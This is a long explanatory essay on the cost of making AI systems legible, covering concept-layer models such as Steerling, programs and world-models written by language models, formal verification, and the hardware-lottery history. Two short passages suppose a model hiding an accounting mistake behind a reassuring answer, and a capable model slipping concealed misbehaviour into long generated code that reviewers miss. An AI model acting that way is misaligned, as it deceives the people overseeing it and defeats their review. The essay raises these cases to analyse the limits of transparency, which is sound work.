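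The team began with 6.6 million documents, which they cut into 44 million short passages. A language model described each passage with a few tags, such as "gaming" or "informational guide", producing about 500 million tags. The team grouped similar tags, discarded poor groups and had a language model name the rest, which gave 33,732 labels. Almost all are topics, from sport to the finer points of mathematics, and about 80 describe tone. The team then trained a smaller network to assign the labels and used it to label the whole training text, well over a trillion tokens.

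A language model chose the names, so they could have sounded sensible without matching anything real. Guide Labs tested this on a sample of 100 concepts by showing people only the words most typical of each one. People said that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of their answers, and that they didn't in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, other people rated possible names without knowing where the names came from. The language model's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by people averaged 3.50. The names therefore describe the word lists reasonably well where the lists make sense.

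### How the concepts enter the prediction

Steerling works like an ordinary transformer until just before the end. At that point, the network has summed up everything it has worked out about the next prediction in one long list of numbers, *h*. An ordinary model turns *h* directly into a score for every word. Steerling first divides it into three parts:

*h* = Σᵢ *k*ᵢ*K*ᵢ + Σⱼ *u*ⱼ*U*ⱼ + *ε*.

The first sum covers the named concepts. Each concept has a fixed list of numbers, *K*ᵢ, and a number between 0 and 1, *k*ᵢ, that measures how active it is. The second sum has the same form but covers about 101,000 further concepts that the model learns on its own during training and that have no names at that stage. The last term, *ε*, is the remainder.

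To score a candidate word, the model multiplies *h* by that word's own list of numbers, *w*. The score therefore splits up in the same way:

score = Σᵢ *k*ᵢ(*K*ᵢ · *w*) + Σⱼ *u*ⱼ(*U*ⱼ · *w*) + *ε* · *w*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the word "verdict" scores 3.4, with 1.8 coming from the concept "criminal trials", 0.4 from "formal tone", 0.9 from the unnamed concepts and 0.3 from the remainder. Someone who removes "criminal trials" and changes nothing else knows in advance that the score will drop to 1.6. In the later stages of training, Guide Labs limited each prediction to 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts to keep the list of contributions short enough to read.

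The design passes the test for built-in transparency proposed in the survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues, because the concepts lie on the path of the computation. The loss in performance can still be small, because the remainder is defined as *h* minus the two sums. The three parts therefore always add up to the *h* that the network had already produced, and in normal use no information is lost on the way to the output.

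The training encourages the model to use its concepts. The program sometimes replaces the model's estimates of the concepts with the correct labels. It also randomly removes parts of the remainder, so a model that stores too much information there makes worse predictions. Madsen and colleagues also tried leaving out the remainder, so that every prediction had to go through the concepts, but the model lost so much ability that they put the remainder back.

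After the main stages of training, the concepts accounted for about 88% of the size of the contributions to a prediction. That figure includes the unnamed concepts, so a person can read a smaller share from the labels.

### Comparing the same model with and without concepts

Madsen and colleagues measured the transparency tax by training many small models of two types, each with and without the concept layer. The first type was ordinary language models, which predict the next token. The second was diffusion models, like Steerling, which fill in hidden tokens a block at a time. The team trained models of different sizes at several fixed amounts of computing, recorded the lowest loss for each amount, and fitted a curve to show how that loss falls as computing increases.

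For the ordinary models, doubling the computing power lowered the loss by about 4.1% without the concept layer and 4.7% with it. For the diffusion models, the figures were 3.6% and 4.9%. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the concept layer adds a small, fixed penalty that doesn't grow with model size. They also found that larger models recognised the named concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder.

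Models with concepts improve faster along these curves, and if the trends continued, they would eventually be better than models without them. The team doesn't claim that this will happen, and attributes the faster improvement to the concept layer's nearly fixed size. The layer takes up about 89% of all parameters in the smallest models, which probably holds them back, but only about 4% in Steerling. The weak results of the smallest models make the curve start too high and so fall more steeply, whatever happens later.

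The evidence also covers a narrower range of computing than the three orders of magnitude given in the paper's summary. The small models without concepts cover a 17-fold range and those with concepts a 31-fold range, and the two ranges overlap by a factor of ten. Steerling used about 250 times as much computing as the largest small model, and Guide Labs didn't train a version of it without concepts. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a concept layer reduces performance only slightly in small models, but at 8 billion parameters the effect has to be inferred from other companies' models.

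### How Steerling compares with other models

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling with six open models of about the same size. On seven standard tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics, Steerling averaged 51.6%, about 11% lower than the other models' average of 57.8%. The team reports that the other models had used 2 to 16 times as much computing. Steerling did better than Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, both from 2023, and worse than the other four. The best, OLMo 2 7B, scored 67.3%.

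The difference reflects more than the transparency tax. Steerling had an advantage over the 2023 models because its makers could use better training text that appeared later. It also had handicaps unrelated to concepts. Its training text contained little mathematics or code, and for much of the training run the program hid so many words that the model's general knowledge got worse. A further stage of training repaired part of the damage.

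LLaDA 8B is probably the fairest comparison, because it is also a diffusion model but has no concept layer. It was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens, against Steerling's 1.35 trillion, and averaged 61.8%, about ten points more than Steerling. Without the two mathematics tests, the gap shrinks to about four points. The concept layer may therefore have lowered Steerling's score by a few points, or by very little.

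The gap was wider after Guide Labs trained the model to follow instructions, as developers do before releasing a chatbot. On a different set of six tests, Steerling averaged 33.6%, which is 26% below the 45.4% average of five similar models. Developers differ a lot in how much work they put into this stage, so the wider gap could reflect less effort as well as a weaker model. All of these models are far less capable than the best models of 2026.

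Guide Labs, which sells a product based on Steerling, made these measurements itself. It has released the model, so other researchers can check the explanations. But the released model isn't enough to check the transparency tax, which would require training an 8-billion-parameter model twice on the same text, with and without the concept layer.

### Why the two costs are so different

In OpenAI's quotation circuit, a reader can follow every step from the opening mark to the closing one. In Guide Labs' Steerling, a reader can see that "criminal trials" raised the score of "verdict", but not why the network treated "criminal trials" as relevant. The layers that determine this contain nearly all of the computation and are as opaque as those of any other transformer. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

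This matters most when the danger lies in the model's reasoning. Suppose a model helping with a company's accounts hides a mistake. Steerling might show that concepts such as "financial reporting" and "reassuring tone" were active, but both would be equally active in an honest answer. With a traceable model, researchers could in principle see that it had detected the mistake and that this led to the reassuring tone, though nobody has traced anything nearly that complicated.

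The labels can also mislead. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. Removing the concept would still change the score by exactly the stated amount, but the name would describe only part of what had been removed. Wentworth raised the same problem about causal diagrams. Training on labelled text reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. A language model rated how well the names of a sample of concepts matched the words those concepts promote, and the average rating was 3.8 out of 5.

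Readable concepts are still useful for controlling a model. Guide Labs could push its model towards a subject by strengthening the matching concept. In a test of 72 concepts, this brought out the chosen subject more strongly than asking for it in the prompt, but the text was less fluent. Extra training improved both the steering and the fluency, and in a separate trial it had almost no effect on the model's other abilities. This might be enough for a company that wants to keep a chatbot away from certain subjects.

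Steerling is only partly legible by the definition used so far, because its makers can say what many of its parts represent at the last step but not why the whole model behaves as it does. The sparse models come much closer to the full definition, but only for a few simple behaviours. The small transparency tax for a concept layer is therefore weak evidence that the tax for full legibility would be small, and the large tax for sparsity doesn't show that every kind of transparency has a large one.

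### Designs in between

Sparse weights are one of several ways to make the inside of a network more readable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, also lists training methods that limit how many features are active at once or how many earlier tokens an attention head can draw on. Two older designs help show how much the transparency tax varies.

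In 2022 researchers at Anthropic changed the formula that sets how strongly each neuron responds. With the new formula, called the softmax linear unit, the most active neurons in a layer suppress the others, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons. In blind tests, the share of neurons that people could quickly make sense of rose from about 35% to about 60%, and the models performed about as well as before. But the researchers suspected that some concepts had become harder to find, because weak signals could still get through.

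Stanford researchers introduced the Backpack language model in 2023. Like Steerling, it is simple only in its last step. It gives each word in the vocabulary 16 fixed lists of numbers, which often turn out to match different aspects of the word's meaning. To predict the next word, it adds up the lists for all the words so far, each multiplied by a weight. Anyone can see how much each aspect of each word contributed, and changing one of a word's lists changes the model's behaviour in every text containing that word. But an ordinary transformer computes the weights, and that part remains opaque. A Backpack needed 170 million parameters, about 37% more, to predict text about as well as an ordinary model with 124 million.

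Across these four designs, the transparency tax is low when the developer only needs to label neurons or the last step, but it rises steeply when the developer wants to follow the connections between parts. The comparison is rough because each team measured the tax differently and used models of a different size.

| Design | What becomes legible | Largest scale tested | Measured tax |
|---|---|---|---|
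| Weight-sparse transformer | Whole circuits for simple tasks, down to single connections | Tens of millions of non-zero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computing for equal ability |
| Steerling-8B | How much each concept adds to a word's score; the network that detects the concepts stays opaque | 8 billion parameters | Small in models with up to 3 × 10²⁰ operations of training; at full size, 11% below similar models that used more computing, and 26% below after instruction training |
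| Backpack language model | How much each aspect of each earlier word adds to the prediction; the choice of weights stays opaque | 170 million parameters | About 37% more parameters for equal loss |
| Softmax linear unit | More of the single neurons, but not the connections between them | 64 layers | Little or none |

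## Legible programs and world-models written by learned systems

Developers can get a readable system from an opaque neural network by having it write an ordinary program and then running only that program. People then need to understand only the program. Nvidia's agents, for example, rewrote satisfiability solvers, and the improved solvers were still source code.

Program synthesis is the automatic search for source code that meets a specification or fits data. Early methods tried one combination of instructions after another, which works only for very short programs. With 20 possible instructions at each step, there are about ten trillion ten-step programs. A language model has learned from a vast amount of human code, so its first guess is often nearly right, and it can use an error report to decide which line to change.

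Some of these programs are policies, which choose what to do. Others are world-models, which predict what will happen next, so that a planner can try out actions in the program before taking them. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world-models for language-model agents, cites as one advantage of this approach that the language model writes the code but is not used when the code runs, so the same input always gives the same prediction.

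### One rule from ten button presses

*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes a system that learns unfamiliar computer games by using a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, to write a Python program that predicts the result of each action. The games come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that gives the player no instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has to find out what the controls do, which cells belong together as objects, and how to win.

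In a simplified version of one game, the player's piece stands in column 2. The system presses button 4, and the piece moves to column 3. The language model proposes a rule that button 4 adds 1 to the piece's column. The system runs this rule on every move it has recorded and compares the predictions with what happened. After ten presses, the piece has moved six times and stayed still four times, so the rule is wrong in four cases.

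These games involve no randomness, so a mixed record suggests that the rule leaves something out. The system measures how mixed the record is. If a result has occurred *c* times in *n* presses, and there are two possible results, its estimated probability is

*q* = (*c* + 1) / (*n* + 2),

and the uncertainty is −Σ *q* log₂ *q*, added up over both results. This is 1 when the two results look equally likely and approaches 0 when only one of them ever occurs. For six moves and four failures it is 0.98.

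The language model then compares the six cases with the four and suggests checking for a wall on the right. The piece moved in all six cases with open space and in none of the four with a wall. Splitting the record this way lowers the average uncertainty to 0.59, and more presses that confirmed the pattern would lower it further. The revised rule adds 1 to the column only if there is no wall in the next cell. It reproduces all ten results, so the system keeps it. Anyone can read and test the rule, even though nobody can explain how the network arrived at the suggestion to check for walls.

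Once the program matches the record, a planner uses it to search for a sequence of actions that should win the level. The system carries out the plan and checks every prediction along the way. If a prediction is wrong, it abandons the plan and collects a few more examples before repairing the program.

A program could also match the record by looking up each recorded move instead of encoding the rule, so OPINE-World rejects any program that refers to the file of recorded moves. From time to time, a separate language-model reviewer checks for subtler problems, such as numbers that fit only one level's layout.

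### How well OPINE-World plays

Courtis and colleagues tested the system on the 25 public games, with up to 2,000 actions per game. It completed 20 games and 160 of the 183 levels. It scored 78.4% on the benchmark's main measure, which compares the number of actions a player needs with the number people need. The same language model scored 1.5% without the added machinery.

Writing programs accounts for only part of that difference, because the system also includes a planner, a memory and a method for choosing experiments. When Courtis and colleagues removed the uncertainty measure that guides the experiments, the score fell to 58.2% and the number of completed games to 12. In one game, the version without this measure kept rearranging pieces it had already modeled and never learned how a button behaved. A rival system that also writes and tests programs scored 63.7%.

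To study one difficult game more closely, the researchers gave the system a fixed record of 757 actions and tested the resulting programs on 100,000 new moves. The programs were about 1,000 lines long and predicted 84% of the new moves exactly, which shows that a program can match everything in the record and still get new moves wrong.

OPINE-World needs little experience but a lot of computing. A single game uses up to two billion tokens, including those the language model reads. The system also works only where the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and where everything happens in distinct steps. Courtis and colleagues say that worlds with chance or continuous movement would require major extensions.

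### Learning from a single life

In *One Life to Learn*, Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025) had already tried to model a world with random events. Their system, OneLife, learns the rules of Crafter, a small survival game in which the player gathers wood and stone, makes tools and fights zombies. A language model explores the game once, until the player dies or time runs out, with no goal except to learn how things work. A language model then writes many small laws to explain what happened, each with a condition and an effect. For example, if the player faces stone and has a pickaxe, mining adds one stone to the inventory and turns the tile to grass.

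Several laws may disagree about the same thing. One law for skeletons makes them stand still, and another lets them wander. OneLife therefore gives each law *i* a weight *θ*ᵢ and combines their predictions:

*p*(*v*) ∝ Πᵢ *φ*ᵢ(*v*)^*θ*ᵢ,

where *φ*ᵢ(*v*) is the probability that law *i* gives to outcome *v*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the standing-still law gives 0.9 to staying put and 0.05 to a step in each direction, while the wandering law gives a third to each. If the standing-still law has a weight of 0.5, the combined prediction is about 68% for staying put and 16% for each step. Gradient training sets the weights, but each weight belongs to a law that a person can read.

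Khan and colleagues compared this with the method of PoE-World, an earlier system. They gave both methods the same exploration and the same laws, so the methods differed only in how they weighted the laws. OneLife did better in 16 of 23 scenarios, each testing one part of the game, such as collecting water or making a sword.

OneLife's absolute results were modest. Given the true next state of the game mixed with false ones that broke the game's rules, it ranked the true one first 18.7% of the time, compared with 10.8% for PoE-World's method and 8.5% for random guessing. When OneLife had to predict the whole next state, it got about nine of roughly 150 details wrong.

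The model was still good enough for some simple planning. In each of three tests, its scores correctly identified the better of two plans. One test compared making a sword before fighting zombies with fighting at once. The model gave fighting at once a score of 1.67, when the true score was 1.0.

OneLife also does not have to find the objects itself, because Khan and colleagues rebuilt Crafter to supply a list of every object with its position and health. OPINE-World has to find the objects in coloured cells, which is harder, but still far easier than finding them in a camera image.

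### Written policies against reinforcement learning

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) compared written programs with trained networks in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*. They gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-6 Astra, the source code of various simulated worlds and asked it to write policies. Codex could test its drafts. The finished program played without help from the language model and received only the observations that the trained networks received.

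The written policies beat standard reinforcement learning on 15 of 16 tasks, which included StarCraft battles, navigating rooms and landing a spacecraft. They also needed far fewer steps in the simulated world. In a task where the player has to find a key and open a door, Codex reached the target success rate after 1,789 steps, while DreamerV3, which trains a policy inside a learned world-model, needed 400,000. *Code to Control* (2026) reports a similar gap for the video game Pong. Its system found a winning program after seven calls to a language model and about 25,000 steps, while the strongest network trained by ordinary reinforcement learning used 20 million steps.

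Precise movement was harder, and DreamerV3 ended up better at making a two-legged robot walk. In other experiments, Codex wrote policies from recorded data without any practice. Its programs averaged 59.9 points on nine tasks with running and hopping robots, compared with 80.6 for the best trained method. On six tasks with a robotic hand, they scored half as much as a network that simply imitated the recordings.

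These comparisons favour the written programs in some ways. Zhang and colleagues counted only steps in the simulated world, leaving out the computing that Codex used and the enormous training behind GPT-6 Astra. The tasks are also well-known benchmarks, so the model's training data probably included descriptions of them and even solutions. Giving Codex access to the source code helped surprisingly little. Without it, Codex did as well or better on half of the 16 tasks, which suggests that much of the relevant knowledge was already in the language model.

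Zhang and colleagues printed parts of the programs, and the purpose of those parts is easy to see. In one StarCraft battle, a ranged soldier retreats when an enemy swordsman comes within 2.8 units, or within 5.7 units if the soldier has just fired. This makes the soldiers shoot, back away and shoot again, which is how good human players control them. It is harder to say why the exact distances are right, as it is with the bonuses in Stockfish's old evaluation.

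The rules could also be fragile. In a battle of eight marines against nine, Codex's program won 85% of the time. When the researchers reduced how far the marines could see, it won 4% of the time, and a rewrite that Codex couldn't test won only 2%. Reinforcement learning won 95% under the same conditions.

Some of the programs weren't made entirely of rules. To control one running robot, Codex wrote a program that fits a statistical model to 10,000 recorded moments and uses it to choose the next movement. A person can read the fitting code without learning why the robot moves a particular joint. A Python program can contain an opaque learned system, so keeping programs legible requires limits on what their author may put in them.

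A world-model can pass every test of its predictions and still lead to bad decisions. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) had language models write the rules of simple games as code, then used tree search to choose moves. In Connect Four, this beat the same language model playing directly by 29 games to 1, and all the paper's experiments together cost about $2. But if none of the test games ended with a diagonal line, for instance, a program that ignored diagonals would still pass, and the search would never choose a move in order to block one.

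### What formalised mathematics shows about labour

The programs so far are short. Mathematics provides better evidence that learned systems can write formal knowledge on a large scale. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a proof is code that spells out every step, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the earlier ones. Until recently, people had to write most of this code by hand. A team led by Georges Gonthier spent six years writing a checked proof of the odd order theorem, one part of the classification of finite simple groups, and finished in 2012.

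AI agents have now formalized the whole classification of finite simple groups. The theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, which are mathematical descriptions of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote a complete Lean version in 24 days. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that this version has 43.1 million lines and about two million declarations, such as definitions and theorems. The work also exposed a problem in a published argument, which the Lean proof avoids by taking a different route.

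Other projects have gone just as quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of agents under one researcher wrote in 11 days. In November, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presented about 16 million lines of Lean formalizing a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry.

Cyc's staff, working at their average pace, would have needed more than 130 person-years to write two million entries. The comparison is rough because Lean declarations and Cyc assertions are different kinds of things, but writing formal statements clearly takes far less labour than it did. Anyone who thinks legible systems failed because people had to type them in therefore has good reason to reconsider their prospects.

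Nobody has shown, though, that agents could now write down common sense in the same way, and mathematics has two advantages. The agents could translate proofs already published in 715 papers and books, while common sense consists largely of what writers leave out. The kernel also rejects a faulty step at once, so an agent can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. No program can check Cyc's facts about peanut butter and tables in this way.

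As a partial substitute, a program could look for contradictions, test whether the statements help predict new texts or videos, or have a second language model review them. These checks would probably catch many mistakes. But nearly everything in Cyc has exceptions, so a contradiction may be harmless, and two language models that learned from similar texts may well make the same error.

### Cognitive Emulation

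In 2023, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI company in London, proposed *Cognitive Emulation*, a way to build a general system out of readable parts. They wanted the system to reason in steps like a person's, so that people could follow the steps and know the limits of what it could do. They called any computation that its makers don't understand "magic" and wanted as little of it as possible. The proposal gave few technical details.

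In late 2024 Conjecture presented a more practical version called "cognitive software". Developers would write out a way of thinking as they would an ordinary program, and call language models for small, well-defined steps. Conjecture published no results showing how either version compares with a frontier model.

The main objection is that the language-model steps are still opaque. For example, a program that approves expense claims might use a language model to extract the amount and date, compare the amount with a limit in ordinary code, and then use a language model to classify the stated purpose as a plausible business expense or not. An auditor can see every intermediate answer, which is an advantage over one long opaque computation, but nobody knows why the model classified one dinner as plausible and another as suspicious.

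Developers could break that question into smaller ones, such as who attended and what they discussed. But they would need to know how a good auditor decides, and the makers of expert systems found it very hard to get such knowledge out of people. If the steps are too large, most of the thinking still takes place inside the language model, but making them small enough to prevent this requires someone to write down the thinking by hand.

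### Standalone world-models

Thane Ruthenis would avoid this by having an automatic process produce the entire readable model. In *Research Agenda* (2025), Ruthenis accepts that symbolic methods have usually failed, but attributes this to using them to learn. A slight change to one of a network's weights usually changes the loss only slightly, so training can adjust the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. But changing one symbol in a program often breaks it, which gives little guidance on what to try next. Ruthenis concludes that the process which finds the model can work in any way, as long as its output is symbolic.

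OPINE-World fits this distinction well, since a neural network does the searching and the result is Python. Ruthenis, who doubted how far language models would go, had in mind a different process based on compression. It aims to find the shortest description of a huge and varied set of data, with length measured in a language people can read, such as Python. If ten thousand recipes rely on the fact that eggs set when heated, stating the fact once and referring back to it is shorter than repeating it. The shortest description should therefore collect what many cases have in common and arrange it in layers.

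A neural network can also be written out in Python, but each of its parameters adds to the length. Ruthenis expects a description in terms of well-chosen concepts to be shorter. Even if the process invented concepts no one has thought of, the shortest way to define them would be to build them from familiar ones in steps that are each simple.

Ruthenis divides the work into three problems. "Abstraction-learning" means finding the higher-level thing that a set of details makes up, such as the cell that a set of molecules forms. Ruthenis considers the theory of this well developed. "Truesight" means recognising a known thing when it turns up in different details. For example, in the Game of Life, where simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off, a pattern called a glider moves across the grid and is made up of different cells at different times. Ruthenis had a solid idea of this problem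 but no formal version.

These two problems depend on each other, because the process needs many examples of a thing to learn the abstraction but needs the abstraction to recognise the examples. Ruthenis had only preliminary ideas for "dataset-assembly", the problem of getting started by sorting raw data into suitable groups. The agenda nevertheless gives an optimistic estimate of three to five years for the whole project.

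It would take a revolution in program induction, the inference of programs from data. No general procedure can find the shortest program for every set of data, so program induction would need very good shortcuts. OPINE-World already needs a lot of computing to learn one small game. Ruthenis mentions the Pile, about 800 gigabytes of text, as a suitable target for compression.

Ruthenis replies that human minds build such models with reasonable resources, and that translating between two programming languages adds only a fixed amount to the length of a description. Neither argument is conclusive, because the brain's methods may not produce anything that others can read, and a limit on the description's length doesn't limit the time needed to find it. Ruthenis also concedes that very compressed code may be cryptic, but treats this as a practical problem that engineers could reduce.

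Ruthenis suggested that once the agenda was fully formalized, AI systems for mathematics could cut years of the remaining work to almost nothing. The proofs of 2026 make that more believable, but such systems can't start on dataset-assembly until somebody has stated it precisely.

The agenda also leaves open how to make the result safe. Ruthenis wants an inert model, with knowledge but no goals. But a process powerful enough to produce it might develop goals of its own, and an accurate model of the world would contain models of agents. Ruthenis thinks this problem is probably solvable but lists it among the possible reasons to abandon the plan.

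### Guaranteed-safe AI

A legible world-model can be useful even if the system that acts is opaque. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues including Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, argues this. In its framework, a world-model describes how actions affect the world, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI system meets the specification in that model, or at least bounds the probability that it does.

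*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot whose specification is to eventually deliver its package and always avoid collisions. Suppose that in the world-model, a worker steps in front of the robot on one trip in 1,000, and the robot fails to stop in one of every 100 such cases. The verifier calculates one collision per 100,000 trips. If the specification allows one per 10,000, the robot may set off.

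This approach separates finding a proof from checking it. A very capable and completely opaque system can find the proof, because a small, well-understood program checks it. People must understand the specification and the world-model, but not the robot's network. Similarly, a mathematician who wants to rely on Axiom's proof has to trust the kernel and read the final theorem with its definitions, but doesn't have to read all 43 million lines.

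The weak point is the world-model. In a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objected that a proof applies to a model of the world and not to the world itself. In Delgrange's example, the robot has learned its way along the main corridor and notices a shortcut that it has rarely used. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, because the robot has never seen the forklifts that drive there. The robot could hit a forklift even though the calculation was correct. Delgrange wants the verifier to track how well the model has been tested in each place, and to mark the shortcut as uncertified.

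Writing a specification for a general system is even harder. "Avoid collisions" is fairly easy to state in logic, but nobody has written a precise definition of harm that would cover medical advice, software and politics. A proof that a system meets the wrong specification may be worse than no proof, because people will trust it.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed the idea with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. By 2026, according to Delgrange's paper, existing methods for verifying a system while it learns required an accurate model in advance, required exact knowledge of how the surroundings behave, or didn't scale to large problems. Delgrange proposes having a language model write world-models in a formal language and revise them when a verifier finds errors. This is the same loop as before with a stricter check, but the paper presents it as a plan,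 not a working system.

### Whether anyone would understand a million lines

A general world-model written by a language model would be much longer than any program tested so far, perhaps a million lines or more. The length alone could be manageable, since a team can share the work. Thousands of programmers maintain the Linux kernel, which has about 40 million lines. But people wrote most of Linux, and someone can usually explain why a given part is there.

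Generated code can come with explanations too. OPINE-World keeps notes in English on which ideas it has rejected and which observations led it to revise its conclusions. When Courtis and colleagues removed the notes, the system needed about twice as many actions to finish the first three levels of their test game. The code's organisation also affects how much of it must be altered in a repair. After a small change to the game's rules, the usual version repaired its program by altering about five lines on average, compared with 314 for a version that had to put all the rules into one function.

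These figures suggest that developers can make generated programs easier to maintain, but a language model did the maintenance. Neither Courtis and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues tested whether people could use the programs to predict what would happen. The apartment-price experiments showed that people don't always benefit from seeing how a model works.

Language models are also very good at choosing suggestive names. According to a comment in OneLife's law for idle skeletons, the law applies to skeletons that aren't otherwise engaged. The code doesn't check this and applies the law in every situation, so someone who read only the names and comments would misunderstand it. Another law uses 20 as the player's maximum health, when in Crafter it is 9. Mistakes like these are easy to find in a 20-line law, but would be much harder to find in a million lines of code.

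### What stays opaque if the author is opaque

A reader can work out what a generated program does, but not always why its author chose one rule over another. The reason matters little if tests or proofs cover everything the program has to do, but it matters more if the author might be trying to deceive. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers competed to write short programs that looked innocent but secretly misbehaved, knowing that suspicious experts would read them. A capable language model could probably hide misbehavior in a long program. A proof would rule out such tricks only for the properties that somebody had specified.

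Omissions are also hard to notice. When OPINE-World fails to discover what a button does, its program contains no wrong line to correct, so a reader would have to already know what the button does to spot the gap.

Most of the general ability also stays in the network that writes the programs. OPINE-World writes a separate program for each game, and Codex wrote a separate policy for each task. Each program can run without the network, but none can learn a new game or task. A company that needs a system for one stable job, such as controlling a machine that engineers already understand, may be able to switch the network off once the program is finished. A general assistant meets new problems every day, so it would have to keep using the network. It could do without the network only if the network wrote a readable program that was itself good at writing programs, and nobody has produced one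 that comes close to a frontier model.

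## Whether competition ruled out the transparent route

Opaque networks now lead on almost every broad task, but we can't tell from this why legible systems fell behind. People who regret the outcome often blame competition that left nobody time to understand what they were building. If they are right, an agreement to slow down might bring legible systems back, but extra time would help much less if the designs themselves were the problem.

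### What each explanation would lead us to expect

Legible designs may simply not have worked, in which case they should have stalled even when they had money, time and no serious rival. In *Logical vs. Analogical*, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, described how this can happen. A rule can seem general inside a toy world, but people find more and more exceptions to it as they widen that world.

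The transparent designs may instead have worked, but too slowly to compete. If so, we should find projects that were still making steady progress when their backers gave up. Projects under no time pressure should also have matched neural networks' results, some years later.

Neural networks may instead have won by luck, because the available chips and funding happened to suit them. If so, transparent designs should have done well whenever hardware and funding favoured them, and new kinds of chip should change which design wins.

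More than one of these explanations can be true. The answer may also differ between hand-written systems, such as Cyc, and networks trained to be readable, such as OpenAI's weight-sparse models.

### Symbolic AI had the money first

According to *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020), most mainstream AI research from the 1960s to the mid-1980s was symbolic. AI students had to learn Lisp or Prolog, programming languages well suited to logic. People who wanted to build neural networks found both languages clumsy, and until the 1990s they had no obvious alternative.

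Governments then paid for a large expansion. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry started the Fifth Generation project, which spent about $400 million over ten years trying to produce computers that could reason, translate and hold a conversation. Its engineers built parallel machines that ran logic programs very fast, but the project ended without a computer that could talk about everyday matters. The American defence agency DARPA responded with Strategic Computing, on which it spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. Much of this went to chips and computer design, and some went to expert systems to advise pilots and naval commanders. American companies also responded, by forming the consortium in which Cyc began.

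Neural networks had no comparable investment when they broke through. In 2012 a group at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a network called AlexNet, which they had trained in about a week on two graphics cards made for video games. The biggest investments in neural networks came after results like this one, so money can't explain the breakthrough.

Even if the computers of 1985 were too slow for any approach to succeed, symbolic programs had another 25 years of faster hardware. Ordinary processors, which run rule-based programs well, became about 1,000 times faster between 1980 and 2010, by Hooker's figures. Programs that mainly needed speed, such as chess programs and satisfiability solvers, improved enormously. Cyc also ran on faster machines, but people still had to write its knowledge. We would expect this pattern if hand-written general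 systems had a problem that neither money nor faster chips could fix.

### The hardware lottery

Some caution is in order, because neural networks also had a poor record until shortly before they succeeded. Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Hooker's main example is the long neglect of neural networks. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had an efficient way to calculate the slope for every weight in a many-layered network, and had used it to train networks designed for images. Most of the field still took decades to accept that deep networks were promising.

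Hooker largely blames the processors. A layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 units requires a million multiplications, none of which has to wait for another. An ordinary processor of the time did only a few at once and had to fetch the numbers from memory through a narrow channel. Graphics chips do thousands at once, because games need the same kind of arithmetic. In 2012 researchers at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

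The special-purpose machines of the 1980s mostly didn't help neural networks. Hooker lists the Fifth Generation machines and the Connection Machine, an American parallel computer, among those designed with logic programming in mind. The available hardware therefore suited symbolic AI better for a long time, which Hooker thinks partly explains why it stayed popular. The hardware lottery explains well why networks succeeded in 2012 and not in 1992, but it doesn't explain why symbolic AI hadn't succeeded by then.

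It is risky to write off a design because of its record. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in 1837 but couldn't get precise enough parts, and engineers rediscovered many of his ideas a century later. Someone who judged neural networks in 1995 by what they could do then would have dismissed them too. A legible design that performs poorly now could likewise become competitive later.

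The weight-sparse networks are the best candidate. In 2020 Hooker wrote that existing chips handled networks with scattered zero weights badly, and expected later chips to do better. OpenAI's researchers ran into this problem. If a new chip could remove the whole 16-fold speed disadvantage, a transparency tax of 100 to 1,000 might fall to about 6 to 60, which would be a big improvement but still a large tax.

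Newer chips may make unusual designs harder to try. Hooker's example is the capsule network, a design for computer vision that ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) similarly warns that transformers could stay dominant because chip makers optimise for them, even if another kind of language model would be better in the long run.

However, researchers can also influence which chips exist. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for hardware that isn't widely available yet, which would give manufacturers a reason to produce it. But a new chip takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, by Hooker's estimate, and manufacturers want a use for it that will last more than three years. They would probably want to see a legible design perform well before building a chip for it, but the design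 might need that chip to perform well.

### Industries that have to give reasons

If competition removed legible systems, they should have survived where the law protects them, and to some extent they have. Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. This is easy with a scorecard, because the lender can list the inputs on which the applicant lost the most points. The applicant in the earlier example would learn that she had used too much of her credit and applied for new credit too often.

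Aviation regulators ask for even more. DO-178C, the usual standard for airliner software, expects developers to trace the code to written requirements. If a software failure could cause a crash, developers must also show by testing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Nobody can trace a single neural network weight to a requirement, so engineers have mostly kept to ordinary code for these critical functions.

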